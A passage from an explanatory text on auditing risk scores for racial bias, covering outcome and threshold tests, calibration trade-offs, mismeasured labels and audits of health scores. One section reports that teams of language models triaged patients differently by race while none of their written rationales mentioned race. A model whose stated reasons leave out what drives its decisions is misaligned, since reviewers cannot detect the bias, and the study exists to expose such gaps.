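A model can also fail the test because it is more accurate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race estimates a risk of 1.15%, which is too low for screening, but about 2% of such patients have diabetes. Under that model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would be screened unnecessarily. The model with race avoids these errors, but it fails the test because it gives different estimates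 to Asian and White patients of the same age and body mass index.

The experiment changes a word or a field in a record, but it is unclear what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping the rest of their life the same. Where someone lives, what they earn and which doctors they have seen may all depend partly on race. Some researchers have tried to define fairness so that it covers these indirect effects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object that such definitions are too restrictive, since under one prominent version the only algorithm allowed is often one that makes the same decision for everyone.

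The test is therefore most useful when a system receives the attribute and there is no good reason for its output to depend on it. For example, the test suits language models that process clinical notes, because notes often state a patient's race in the first line.

### Teams of language models in emergency triage

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, ran this test on language models deciding how urgently emergency patients need care. They wrote short descriptions of 120 real cases from hospital records and made several versions of each that differed by only one word. For example, "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male." The models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

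Wang and colleagues mainly studied teams, in which several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. Developers increasingly use such teams, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. In this study, five copies first answered independently, then revised their answers over two rounds after receiving answers from other copies. A final call to the model combined the results. The researchers tested five models with four patterns of communication, such as a shared pool, where each copy received every other copy's answer, and a chain, where each copy received only the previous one's. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

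Before any discussion, changing the stated race from White to Black moved the urgency rating by at least one level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. When the ratings differed, the Black version usually got the more urgent one (462 times across the five models, compared with 112 for the White version). The bias in the care-management score went in the opposite direction.

The gap remained after discussion. In all 20 combinations, the team's final decision was more urgent for Black patients, by an average of 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. Of the 60 runs, 57 showed a gap in that direction and the other three showed no gap. The effect is small, equivalent on average to moving about one in 23 Black patients up one level, but its consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation.

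Wang and colleagues also report that every model had at least one pattern of communication that amplified its gap, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The copies gave their first answers before communicating, so the pattern could not have affected the initial gap. Yet for one model, Mistral, the initial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four patterns. This chance variation is larger than most of the changes the researchers attribute to discussion. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion, so the safest conclusion is that discussion left the bias roughly unchanged.

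Comparing errors would have shown almost no difference between the Black and White versions of the cases. For the 60 cases with a reliable record of the correct rating, the average errors differed by no more than 0.034 of a level in any model. The models tended to underrate urgency, so their more urgent ratings for Black patients were often slightly closer to the correct ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this does not make the bias harmless, because emergency departments have limited capacity and a patient's place in the queue should depend on the patient's condition, not on a racial label.

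Telling the model to ignore race at the final step changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level and did not consistently reduce it. Removing the patient's race from the text at that step did no better, because the earlier ratings already reflected it, much as past spending in the insurance claims reflected race in the 2019 score. Asking every copy to guard against its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a further run with two of the models, the researchers collected 1,983 written rationales from cases where the team's decision differed by race. None mentioned race, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

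The researchers prefer a different remedy, which is to show each of the five copies a different racial version of the same patient. With a shared pool, this cut the gap between the copy that saw a Black patient and the copy that saw a White one by 67% to 94%. But the team then makes only one decision per patient, so the figure measures disagreement within the team, not a difference between final decisions. In the chain, the same arrangement widened the gap for three of the five models.

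These results come from one source of cases and from publicly downloadable models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026. Other models may behave differently, but an auditor still has to run the swap on the whole system and compare its final decisions, because each decision can look reasonable when read alone.

A much simpler fix was to remove any mention of race from the description given to every copy. This made the gap zero by construction and barely changed accuracy. It worked because only one word in these descriptions indicated the patient's race. Real medical records can reveal race in many other ways, so a system that reads them could pass the swap test and still treat groups unequally, as the care-management score did.

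## Tests that compare outcomes at the same score

An auditor who compares how often a system selects each group has to decide which other variables to hold constant. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the outcomes of the decisions instead. The calibration test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied to the care-management score follows the same logic.

### Becker's outcome test

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) criticized studies of mortgage lending that compared approval rates for White and minority applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. He argued that researchers should instead compare the profits on the loans banks made. A bank that discriminates will accept a barely profitable White applicant but refuse a Black applicant who is just as good a risk. The Black applicants it accepts will therefore be better risks on average, and loans to them should earn more.

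A big practical advantage of this *outcome test* is that the researcher doesn't need to know everything the loan officer knew, because the test relies on what happened after the decision.

The meaning of the result depends on whether the decision helps or harms the person. Higher repayment by Black borrowers suggests that they had to meet a stricter standard to get a loan. In police searches of drivers, a lower success rate for Black drivers suggests discrimination, because it means officers searched them on weaker grounds. A place in a care-management program is a benefit, like a loan, so the test would check whether Black patients in the program are sicker than the White patients in it.

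Becker's argument is about people at the margin, those who only just qualify. Let t be the level of need at which a program starts to accept patients from a given group. If the program holds two groups to the same standard, t is the same for both, and the patients who only just qualify are equally ill. But researchers often can't tell who only just qualified, so they compare averages over everyone selected.

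### Why averages over everyone selected can mislead

Suppose a program accepts every patient with at least four chronic conditions, whichever of two groups the patient belongs to.

| Patients selected | With 4 conditions | With 8 conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue group | 80 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Green group | 20 | 80 | 7.2 |

Everyone needed at least four conditions to get in, but an auditor who applied the outcome test would wrongly conclude that Green patients had to be much sicker. The averages differ only because more of the Green patients are far above the threshold. This is *inframarginality*, where averages over everyone selected can differ between groups even when both faced the same threshold. Forcing the averages to match would do harm, because raising the Blue average to 7.2 would require the program to turn away 75 of the 80 Blue patients with four conditions while still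 accepting every Green patient with four.

The test can also miss a double standard. Suppose the program accepts Green patients with only three conditions, while Blue patients still need four. If it selects 64 Green patients with three conditions and 36 with eight, the Green average is now 4.8, the same as the Blue average.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found an apparent real-world case of this problem in Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the White drivers. They found drugs, weapons or other contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of White drivers. Taken at face value, the outcome test suggests bias against White drivers, while the search rates suggest bias against Black drivers.

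### Estimating the standard itself

Simoiu and colleagues developed a *threshold test*, which tries to estimate t for each group. It assumes that a search happens as follows:

1. The officer judges that a stopped driver has a probability p of carrying contraband. Among drivers of one race stopped by one police department, p follows a bell-shaped or skewed curve (a beta distribution) with its own mean and spread.
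2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then P(p ≥ t), and the success rate, or hit rate, is E[p | p ≥ t]. The data contain only these two numbers for each race in each department, but the mean, the spread and t are all unknown, so very different combinations of the three can produce identical data. In one hypothetical example, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Thresholds of 30% and 35% would explain these figures, but so would thresholds of 30% and 25%, which reverse the direction of discrimination.

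To get a definite answer, the researchers assumed that the mean and the spread each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments.

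| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14 to 16) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3 to 10) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5 to 8) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11 to 16) |

The hit rates for Black and White drivers are only three points apart, but the estimated threshold for White drivers is about twice that for Black drivers. For Asian drivers, hit rates suggest discrimination, but the threshold test shows little difference between their threshold and that of White drivers.

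In Raleigh, the estimated thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers, even though the hit rate was higher for Black drivers. A plausible reason is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of White drivers to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed about half the time, so they raise the average hit rate without showing how officers treat borderline cases.

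The results still depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) caution that threshold estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. They propose a simpler test for decisions that confer a benefit. It finds that a group faces a higher bar only if the system selects its members less often *and* those it selects have better outcomes.

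For example, suppose the care program selects a smaller share of Blue patients than of Green patients, and the Blue patients it selects are sicker than the Green patients it selects. If Blue patients are sicker in general, an equal or lower bar for them would have let in a larger share of them. If they are healthier in general, an equal or lower bar would have made the selected ones healthier on average. Neither happened, so the program must set a higher bar for Blue patients.

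This proof assumes that, as need increases, the Blue share of the people at each level of need either never falls or never rises. The assumption excludes the invented police case with two explanations, in which one group's probabilities are much more spread out than the other's. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, defendants awaiting trial and police stops. They then applied the rule to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

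The rule is conservative and would probably have missed the bias in the care-management score. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, but they were also more likely to score above the 97th percentile, so the result would have been inconclusive.

Another approach looks only at borderline cases. Some courts assign bail judges to defendants more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Researchers can use this to estimate how often released defendants commit misconduct when a slightly stricter judge would have detained them. But Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that even outcomes in borderline cases can be misleading if judges weigh anything besides the risk of misconduct.

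For example, a judge might release people who care for children if their risk is below 30%, and everyone else if it is below 20%, regardless of race. If a larger share of borderline White defendants than borderline Black defendants are carers, borderline White defendants will commit more misconduct, and the judge will appear biased against Black defendants. This can happen even if carers are equally common in both groups, because the groups can have different numbers of people near each cutoff.

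### Comparing people with the same score

An audit of a risk score avoids much of this difficulty because the auditor can see each patient's score. At the upper threshold, the 97th percentile, the health system identified patients by score alone. Patients at that percentile were therefore the marginal ones, and no unrecorded judgment affected whether they were flagged. Obermeyer and colleagues in effect ran Becker's test at this margin. They found an average of 4.8 chronic conditions among Black patients and 3.8 among White patients, so the same score threshold corresponded to more illness for Black patients.

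This advantage holds only if the people compared have nearly the same score. Suppose a hospital correctly predicts every patient's number of conditions but reports only "high need" for anyone with four or more. The high-need patients are then the ones in the table above, where Blue patients average 4.8 conditions and Green patients average 7.2. The category looks miscalibrated even though every prediction is correct.

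Conversely, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a developer can make broad categories look calibrated by using a different cutoff for each group, which hides a double standard. Auditors should therefore ask for the original scores, not just labels such as "low," "medium" and "high."

The same caution applies to one of the 2019 cost comparisons. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients cost 4.4% more than care for White patients, but both scores and costs vary within that group. Black patients made up a larger share of patients at the top of the scale than in the whole sample. If their share also rose within the top 5%, part of the gap could reflect their higher scores rather than an error in predicting their costs.

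### What a calibrated score can hide

A score can be calibrated and still put a group at a disadvantage if it ignores useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without using their race. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which Black and White applicants in the same row are equally likely to default:

| Applicants | Actual risk of default | Bank's score |
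|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 5% | 5% |
| Riverside, steady income | 4% | 20% |
| Riverside, unsteady income | 36% | 20% |

The bank bases its score only on the neighborhood. Half of Riverside's applicants have a steady income, so the average risk there is 20%. The score is calibrated for both races. The bank lends to anyone with a score below 10%, which excludes everyone in Riverside, where most of the Black applicants live. Half of the applicants it refuses are safer than the people it accepts in Hillside.

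Becker's test would not reveal the problem either, because every borrower comes from Hillside, where Black and White borrowers default equally often. The strategy resembles redlining, the now illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods. It also costs the bank money, since it turns away profitable customers. A developer could unintentionally produce the same result by leaving out an important input.

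Calibration across groups doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. If a care score is perfectly calibrated, Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill, and this would still be true if the score were reversed to put the healthiest patients first. An auditor also needs to check how well the score predicts, and whether information left out of it would separate high-risk from low-risk people with the same score.

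In other cases, leaving out an input breaks calibration, and the usual test detects the problem. COMPAS is a commercial score used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, more than 60% of men with a score of seven reoffended, compared with fewer than half of the women with that score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. The score did not take sex into account, so it overstated the risk for women.

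### Why calibration conflicts with equal errors

COMPAS was also accused of racial bias. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White ones to have been rated high-risk. Defenders replied that the score was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can almost never meet both standards of fairness.

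They considered scores that state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group with a score of 0.3, the outcome happens to 30%, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people to whom the outcome happens have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people to whom it does not happen have the same average score in both groups.

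The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores that can take many values. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people to whom the outcome happens) or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof takes a few lines. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of the people to whom the outcome happens, and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

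(1 − b)x + by = b.

Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b), unless y = 1.

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side must be the same too. But the right side differs whenever the base rates differ. In that case, the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1, which forces x to be 0. Everyone who will have the outcome then gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0, which is perfect prediction.

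Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another will need a hospital stay. If a score is calibrated in both groups, and the people who will need a stay average 0.6 in each, then those who won't need one average 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. This gap appears even if nobody treats the groups differently.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate versions of the conditions conflict unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. This applies to human judgment as well as algorithms, since the proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores. The result doesn't establish which condition to give up.

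*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated score can equalize one kind of error across groups, such as the false negative rate, but the result is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. In a care program, that would mean deliberately ignoring information in some patients' records. Corbett-Davies and Goel found something similar when they blurred the predictions for Black defendants in Broward County until both races had the same false positive rate. The blurred predictions were barely better than chance.

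Because of the theorem, a gap in error rates is weak evidence of bias when base rates differ. Long (2020) goes further in *Fairness in machine learning* and argues that equal false positive rates don't track fairness at all. That is too strong as advice to auditors, because a gap in error rates can still lead them to a bad input or a biased label.

This strengthens the case for Obermeyer and colleagues' decision in 2019 to use calibration as the criterion closest to how the health system used the score. Black patients at their hospital were sicker on average, so even a very good score would probably have had unequal error rates, and a developer could have blamed those on the difference in underlying health. A gap in health between groups of patients with the same score is much harder to explain that way, because a score that measured health accurately would not have one. Kleinberg and colleagues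 give another reason to insist on calibration. Without it, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

### From equal need to equal benefit

Becker's test compares people on the result the decision is meant to achieve. For loans and searches, this result is fairly easy to observe. A refused applicant repays nothing and an unsearched driver yields no contraband, so the outcome among those selected is also the effect of selecting them. In care management, however, patients have chronic conditions whether or not a nurse calls them, so how sick they are indicates how much they need help but not how much the program would improve their health.

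Hull, in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, describes these tests as comparing the expected *effects* of a decision on people of different races at the decision-maker's point of indifference. For the care program, the corresponding comparison at the threshold t would be

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | R = t, A = Black] against E[Y(0) − Y(1) | R = t, A = White],

where Y(0) and Y(1) are again a patient's emergency visits and hospital stays without and with the program. The 2019 study compared need, relying on the industry's assumption that the neediest patients benefit most.

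That assumption is enough to rank patients within one group. Comparing groups also requires assuming that the same level of need brings the same benefit in both. The next table combines the actual numbers of conditions at the 97th percentile with invented program effects. In every row, the program prevents 0.20 visits or stays per year for each condition a White patient has.

| Visits or stays prevented per condition in a Black patient | Total for a White patient (3.8 conditions) | Total for a Black patient (4.8 conditions) |
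|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

In all three rows, sicker patients within each group benefit more. But in the last row, the Black patient at the threshold gains slightly less than the White patient despite being sicker. This reversal occurs only if the program is at least 21% less effective per condition for Black patients. If the difference is smaller, the Black patient at the threshold still gains more.

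The program's real effect could be larger or smaller for Black patients than for White patients. A nurse who arranges transport and appointments removes some of the barriers that keep poor patients from getting care, so the program might help Black patients more. But if Black patients trust the health system less, they might use less of what it offers. The 2019 study's checks ruled out a large effect of the program on the audit's health measures in the year of the score, but they don't show which patients benefit over a longer period. A direct test could compare patients just above and just below the threshold, separately by race. That would be difficult at one hospital, because each percentile contains only about 1,000 patient-years, most of them from White patients.

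Even a reliable estimate of benefit might not be a fair basis for choosing patients. Coots and colleagues describe a model for lung cancer screening that predicts how many years of life a scan would add, instead of the risk of cancer. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. Such a model could therefore rank a Black patient below a White patient with the same risk of cancer.

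## When the outcome used to judge the score is itself mismeasured

An audit has to measure an outcome, whether it looks for equal need or equal benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues measured health mainly by counting active chronic conditions, which includes a condition only if a doctor has diagnosed and recorded it. If doctors miss more illness in one group than in another, the audit outcome has the same defect as a biased label. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) points out that fairness audits assume accurate labels, although little is known about how much label errors distort the results.

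### How missed diagnoses change the gap

Suppose that, at some score, Black patients really have five chronic conditions on average and White patients four. Let s be the share of a group's conditions that doctors diagnose and record. The auditor then sees

recorded ratio = true ratio × (s for Black patients / s for White patients).

| Share of conditions recorded | White patients | Black patients | Black patients' excess |
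|---|---|---|---|
| All, in both groups | 4.0 | 5.0 | 25% |
| 90% in both groups | 3.6 | 4.5 | 25% |
| 90% White, 80% Black | 3.6 | 4.0 | 11% |
| 90% White, 72% Black | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0% |
| 80% White, 90% Black | 3.2 | 4.5 | 41% |

The measured percentage gap between the groups doesn't change if the outcome measure misses the same share of illness in both. If it misses a larger share in Black patients, the measured gap shrinks and can disappear even though the true gap remains.

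Doctors probably miss more illness among Black patients than among White patients. At the 2019 study's hospital, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. Researchers studying veterans with heart failure or pneumonia similarly warned that adjusting for illness with insurance claims may bias racial comparisons if doctors are less likely to identify and code minority patients' other conditions (Medical Xpress, 2021).

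Kidney disease is one example, because the race adjustment described earlier could delay Black patients' diagnoses. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of the race-free equation at the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US military veterans. The estimated total number of veterans with kidney disease did not change, but the number of Black veterans in stages 3 and 4 rose. Before the equation changed, an auditor counting recorded diagnoses could have missed some of that illness.

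If the hospital in the 2019 study recorded 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients', the true averages at the 97th percentile would have been 4.2 and 6.0 instead of 3.8 and 4.8. The Black patients' excess would then be 42%, not 26%. Underdiagnosis of Black patients therefore makes the 2019 finding conservative. But when an audit finds no gap, there may still be one that the records don't show.

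The records could also overstate how much sicker Black patients were than White patients. Black patients at the hospital had more emergency visits and spent more days as inpatients, and hospital stays tend to add many diagnoses to a patient's record. Doctors can also record an illness that the patient doesn't have. But for recording differences alone to produce the whole 26% gap, the records would have to be about 21% less complete for White patients than for Black patients. That seems unlikely, because White patients saw their doctors more often.

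For yes-or-no outcomes, *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that when a model looks fair against a flawed label, its true unfairness is proportional to the difference between the groups' error rates in that label. This unfairness also grows as the model gets better at predicting the flawed label.

### What laboratory results add

The biomarkers in the 2019 study don't depend on what a doctor wrote in the record, but only tested patients have them. An undiagnosed illness lowers a patient's count of conditions, whereas a missing blood test removes the patient from the average, which can distort a comparison between groups in either direction. Suppose half the patients in each group have an HbA1c of 5.5% and half have 7.5%, so the true average is 6.5% in both. Doctors test every White patient and every Black patient at 7.5%, but only half of the Black patients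 at 5.5%. The tested Black patients then average 6.8%, and a gap of 0.3 points appears between two equally healthy groups. If the sickest Black patients never reached a doctor, the same comparison would make Black patients look healthier than they are.

The same reading can also mean different things in different groups. List and colleagues give the example of azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctors reduce or stop it when a patient's white cell count falls too low, but laboratories base the normal range largely on White populations. Some people, more often those of African ancestry, have a harmless genetic trait that gives them a naturally lower count, so doctors took some Black patients off the drug unnecessarily. An auditor who treated a low count as a sign of illness would make the same mistake.

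The illness count and the biomarkers are stronger evidence together than either is alone. If there were no real difference in health, it would take two errors to explain both results. Doctors would have to have recorded Black patients' illnesses more completely, and the biomarkers would also have to be misleading, either because doctors tested a sicker selection of Black patients or because the readings mean something different by race. This is possible, but it is harder to believe when five biomarkers measure different parts of the body.

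### A blood test for everyone

The problem of untested patients disappears if researchers test everyone. In the national survey that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used for their diabetes models, participants reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and the whole survey population also took a blood test. The researchers could therefore compare a label based on doctors' diagnoses with a better one, which counted people as diabetic if they had either a diagnosis or a positive test. (The diagnosis still adds something, because treatment can bring a diabetic patient's blood sugar down to normal.)

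Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed someone with diabetes, using age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. When they checked it against the better label, the model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for White people. At the same predicted risk, people in those three groups were more likely than White people to have diabetes. The researchers think unequal access to care is part of the reason, since people who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis.

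Including race as an input usually corrects this kind of miscalibration, but it could not here because the model used race to predict who gets diagnosed. An auditor with only the doctors' diagnoses would probably have found the model well calibrated and approved it.

### Milliman's test of its own scores

The most direct challenge to the 2019 result is Milliman's test of its own cost-predicting scores. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020), who both work at Milliman, applied the 2019 definition of bias to two of the firm's models for Medicare patients. The firm had an obvious interest in the test's result.

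Rode and Leida used a 5% national sample of Medicare claims, which the firm had not used to build the models. Each person's risk score came from the 2016 claims, and their number of chronic conditions came from the 2017 claims. White beneficiaries were older on average (72 versus 66), so Rode and Leida drew a random group of White beneficiaries with the same spread of ages as the Black ones. This left 135,247 people of each race. They repeated the draw twice to check that the results didn't depend on which White beneficiaries they picked.

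The table shows the average number of chronic conditions among people with the highest 3% of scores.

| Model and sample | White | Black | Black patients' excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, first sample | 21.7 | 21.5 | −0.8% |
| Machine learning, second sample | 21.8 | 21.6 | −1.0% |
| Machine learning, third sample | 21.4 | 21.6 | 0.8% |
| Regression, first sample | 22.1 | 22.1 | −0.1% |
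| Regression, second sample | 22.1 | 22.1 | 0.2% |
| Regression, third sample | 22.0 | 22.1 | 0.4% |

The differences are tiny and change sign from sample to sample. Rode and Leida also resampled the first group 10,000 times, and for the machine-learning model the difference in the top 3% never exceeded 5%. Chance therefore can't explain the absence of a gap like the 26% found in 2019. The different result must have another explanation, and there are three main candidates.

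Rode and Leida favor the models' inputs as the explanation. The models don't use past cost and make little use of procedure codes, so they have less information about who tends to receive less care. This fits the earlier derivation, in which past spending carried the racial difference into the score. But they offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they didn't test it by adding past cost to a model and repeating the comparison.

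The population may matter at least as much. At the 2019 hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. In the first Medicare sample, Black beneficiaries had almost the same number of conditions as White beneficiaries (9.4 against 9.3) but cost about 7% more, $978 a month against $915. A cost label understates a group's illness only if the group costs less when equally ill. Black beneficiaries did not cost less by this rough comparison, so a model that used past cost might have passed the same test. Everyone in the sample had the same public insurance, which may have narrowed differences in access. The sample also excluded people in hospice care and people who had end-stage kidney disease in 2016.

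The third candidate is the audit outcome. The scores used diagnoses from one year's claims, and Milliman's own software counted conditions using diagnoses from the next year's claims. If a Black patient has heart disease that no doctor ever records, the score and the count are both too low, so comparing them can miss the error. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their analysis can't capture unrecorded diagnoses. They had no laboratory results, so they couldn't repeat the 2019 study's biomarker check.

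*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* shows that incomplete records can cause real errors in a score. Records of family history were less complete for Black participants, and a model without race underpredicted their risk. Adding race to the model raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. If the outcome had come from equally incomplete records, the researchers might have missed the underprediction.

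Milliman found 21.5 recorded conditions for Black patients and 21.7 for White patients. If Black patients truly had 26% more conditions, their records would have to be about 22% less complete than White patients' records to produce this result. That is a large gap for people with some 20 recorded conditions each, who must see doctors often. If the true excess were 5%, the records would have to be only about 6% less complete, which is easy to believe.

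The test is therefore fairly good evidence that these two scores did not have a gap as large as the one found in 2019, but much weaker evidence about whether they had a small one. Milliman also chose the data and the outcome, though Rode and Leida reported the results for every sample, including the unmatched one, and described the test's main weakness themselves. An independent team could settle much of the matter by adding past cost to the same models and checking the scores against laboratory results.

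### A score that predicts hospital stays and deaths

One way to avoid the problem of missed diagnoses is to use an outcome that is hard to miss, such as hospitalization or death. The VA's Care Assessment Need (CAN) score predicts these outcomes and covers more than five million veterans, according to HMP Global Learning Network. List and colleagues describe it as six models, which predict hospitalization, death, or either one, over 90 days or a year. Their inputs include medical conditions, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and past use of VA services, but not race. The VA updates the scores every week. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a version in which the VA converts each predicted probability into a percentile from 0 to 99.

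These labels don't involve cost, but the score still raised concerns about racial unfairness. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* describes an analysis of 4,332,315 veterans who had visited primary care in 2016. Black veterans had lower scores on average than White veterans and a higher false negative rate. The team concluded that the score somewhat underestimates Black veterans' risk of death.

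Age seems to be the main reason the scores differ. It is the most influential input in the one-year model for death, and Black veterans in the data were younger. Once the researchers also matched veterans by age, Black and White veterans had equivalent scores. This doesn't show that the scores are right, because List and colleagues report that Black veterans die earlier than White veterans. If a 60-year-old Black veteran has a higher risk of death than a 60-year-old White veteran with similar records, giving them equal scores is a mistake.

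A difference in false negative rates doesn't show whether the score is biased either. As in the earlier cancer screening example, a group with more people at low risk, such as a younger one, can have a higher false negative rate even when every risk estimate is correct. The Pennsylvania team also tried reweighting the data, adding interactions between inputs and fitting a separate model for each race, but none of these removed the gap. A separate model for Black veterans should get their average risk about right, so the remaining gap probably comes at least partly from how risk is spread within each group. The team instead concludes that a fair score will need more detailed data on veterans' social circumstances. Comparing death rates among Black and White veterans with the same score would be a more informative test.

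Deaths are also better measured than hospital stays. A stay depends on whether the patient reaches a hospital and whether a doctor decides to admit them. Poor access to hospitals can make a sick group look healthy, while poor access to primary care can make a group look sicker than it is by letting manageable illnesses become emergencies.

### When patients' own reports expose a flawed grade

Some clinical measures are wrong even when they are recorded carefully. A 2021 study of knee pain by Obermeyer, Mullainathan and three others used X-rays from 4,172 people in the United States who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Black patients reported much worse pain than the other patients, by 10.6 points on a standard questionnaire.

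Radiologists judge how damaged a knee is with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. If Black patients had more pain only because their knees were more damaged, the difference in pain should shrink among people with the same grade. It fell only from 10.6 points to 9.7. Earlier researchers had taken results like this as a sign that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. But the grade could also have missed painful damage.

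To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict a different label, each patient's reported pain, from the X-ray alone. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose images were not in the training data.

| Measure of severity held constant | Remaining difference in pain | Share of the difference explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (95% interval 3 to 16) |
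| Neural network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (95% interval 33 to 56) |

The network's only information about patients came from the X-ray. If it could account for more of the racial difference in pain than the grade did, some of the extra pain must be associated with features of the X-ray that the grade leaves out. This could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for surgery if it has severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage by the network's prediction instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

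However, a network can use patterns in an X-ray that have nothing to do with damage. Dartmouth Health describes an experiment in which models used X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Knees don't show what people eat or drink, so the models must have relied on other patterns associated with these habits. In the pain study, a network that could recognize Black patients from their X-rays might have learned only that they report more pain. Holding its prediction constant would then remove part of the racial difference in pain without revealing anything about their knees.

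The researchers partly answered this by showing that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within each racial group, and they found no sign that it relied on image artifacts or on one hospital's equipment. The best evidence comes from a version trained without Black patients, which could hardly have learned to link being Black with pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the radiologists' grade did, or roughly a fifth of the total. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups of patients explained 4.9 times as much on average. The lower figure is the safer estimate of what the grade misses, although diverse training data may also have helped the network learn real signs of damage that are more common in Black patients.

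Pain reports are imperfect too, since mood, stress and expectations affect them. The study worked because the researchers used the X-ray to check how much of the reported pain corresponded to something visible in the image, so they didn't have to choose between the patient's report and the radiologist's grade.

### What an auditor can conclude without a perfect outcome

An auditor can do much the same by comparing several imperfect outcomes. This helps most when their errors have different causes. Deaths, blood tests and patients' own reports can all be misleading, but usually for different reasons, so a gap that appears in all of them is hard to dismiss as measurement error. Agreement between two counts of diagnoses from the same insurance claims is much weaker evidence, because both counts can contain the same errors.

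An auditor can also calculate how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion, as in the Milliman example above. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal risk scores, where arrests stand in for offenses. To use the method, the auditor needs to assume how many people have an unrecorded outcome, but not who they are.

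Here is their result for the false negative rate, with illness in place of offending. Within one group of patients, let L be the share who are recorded as ill and whom the score left out, F the share who are recorded as ill and whom the score flagged, and α the share who are ill without any record of it. If nobody has a false diagnosis, then

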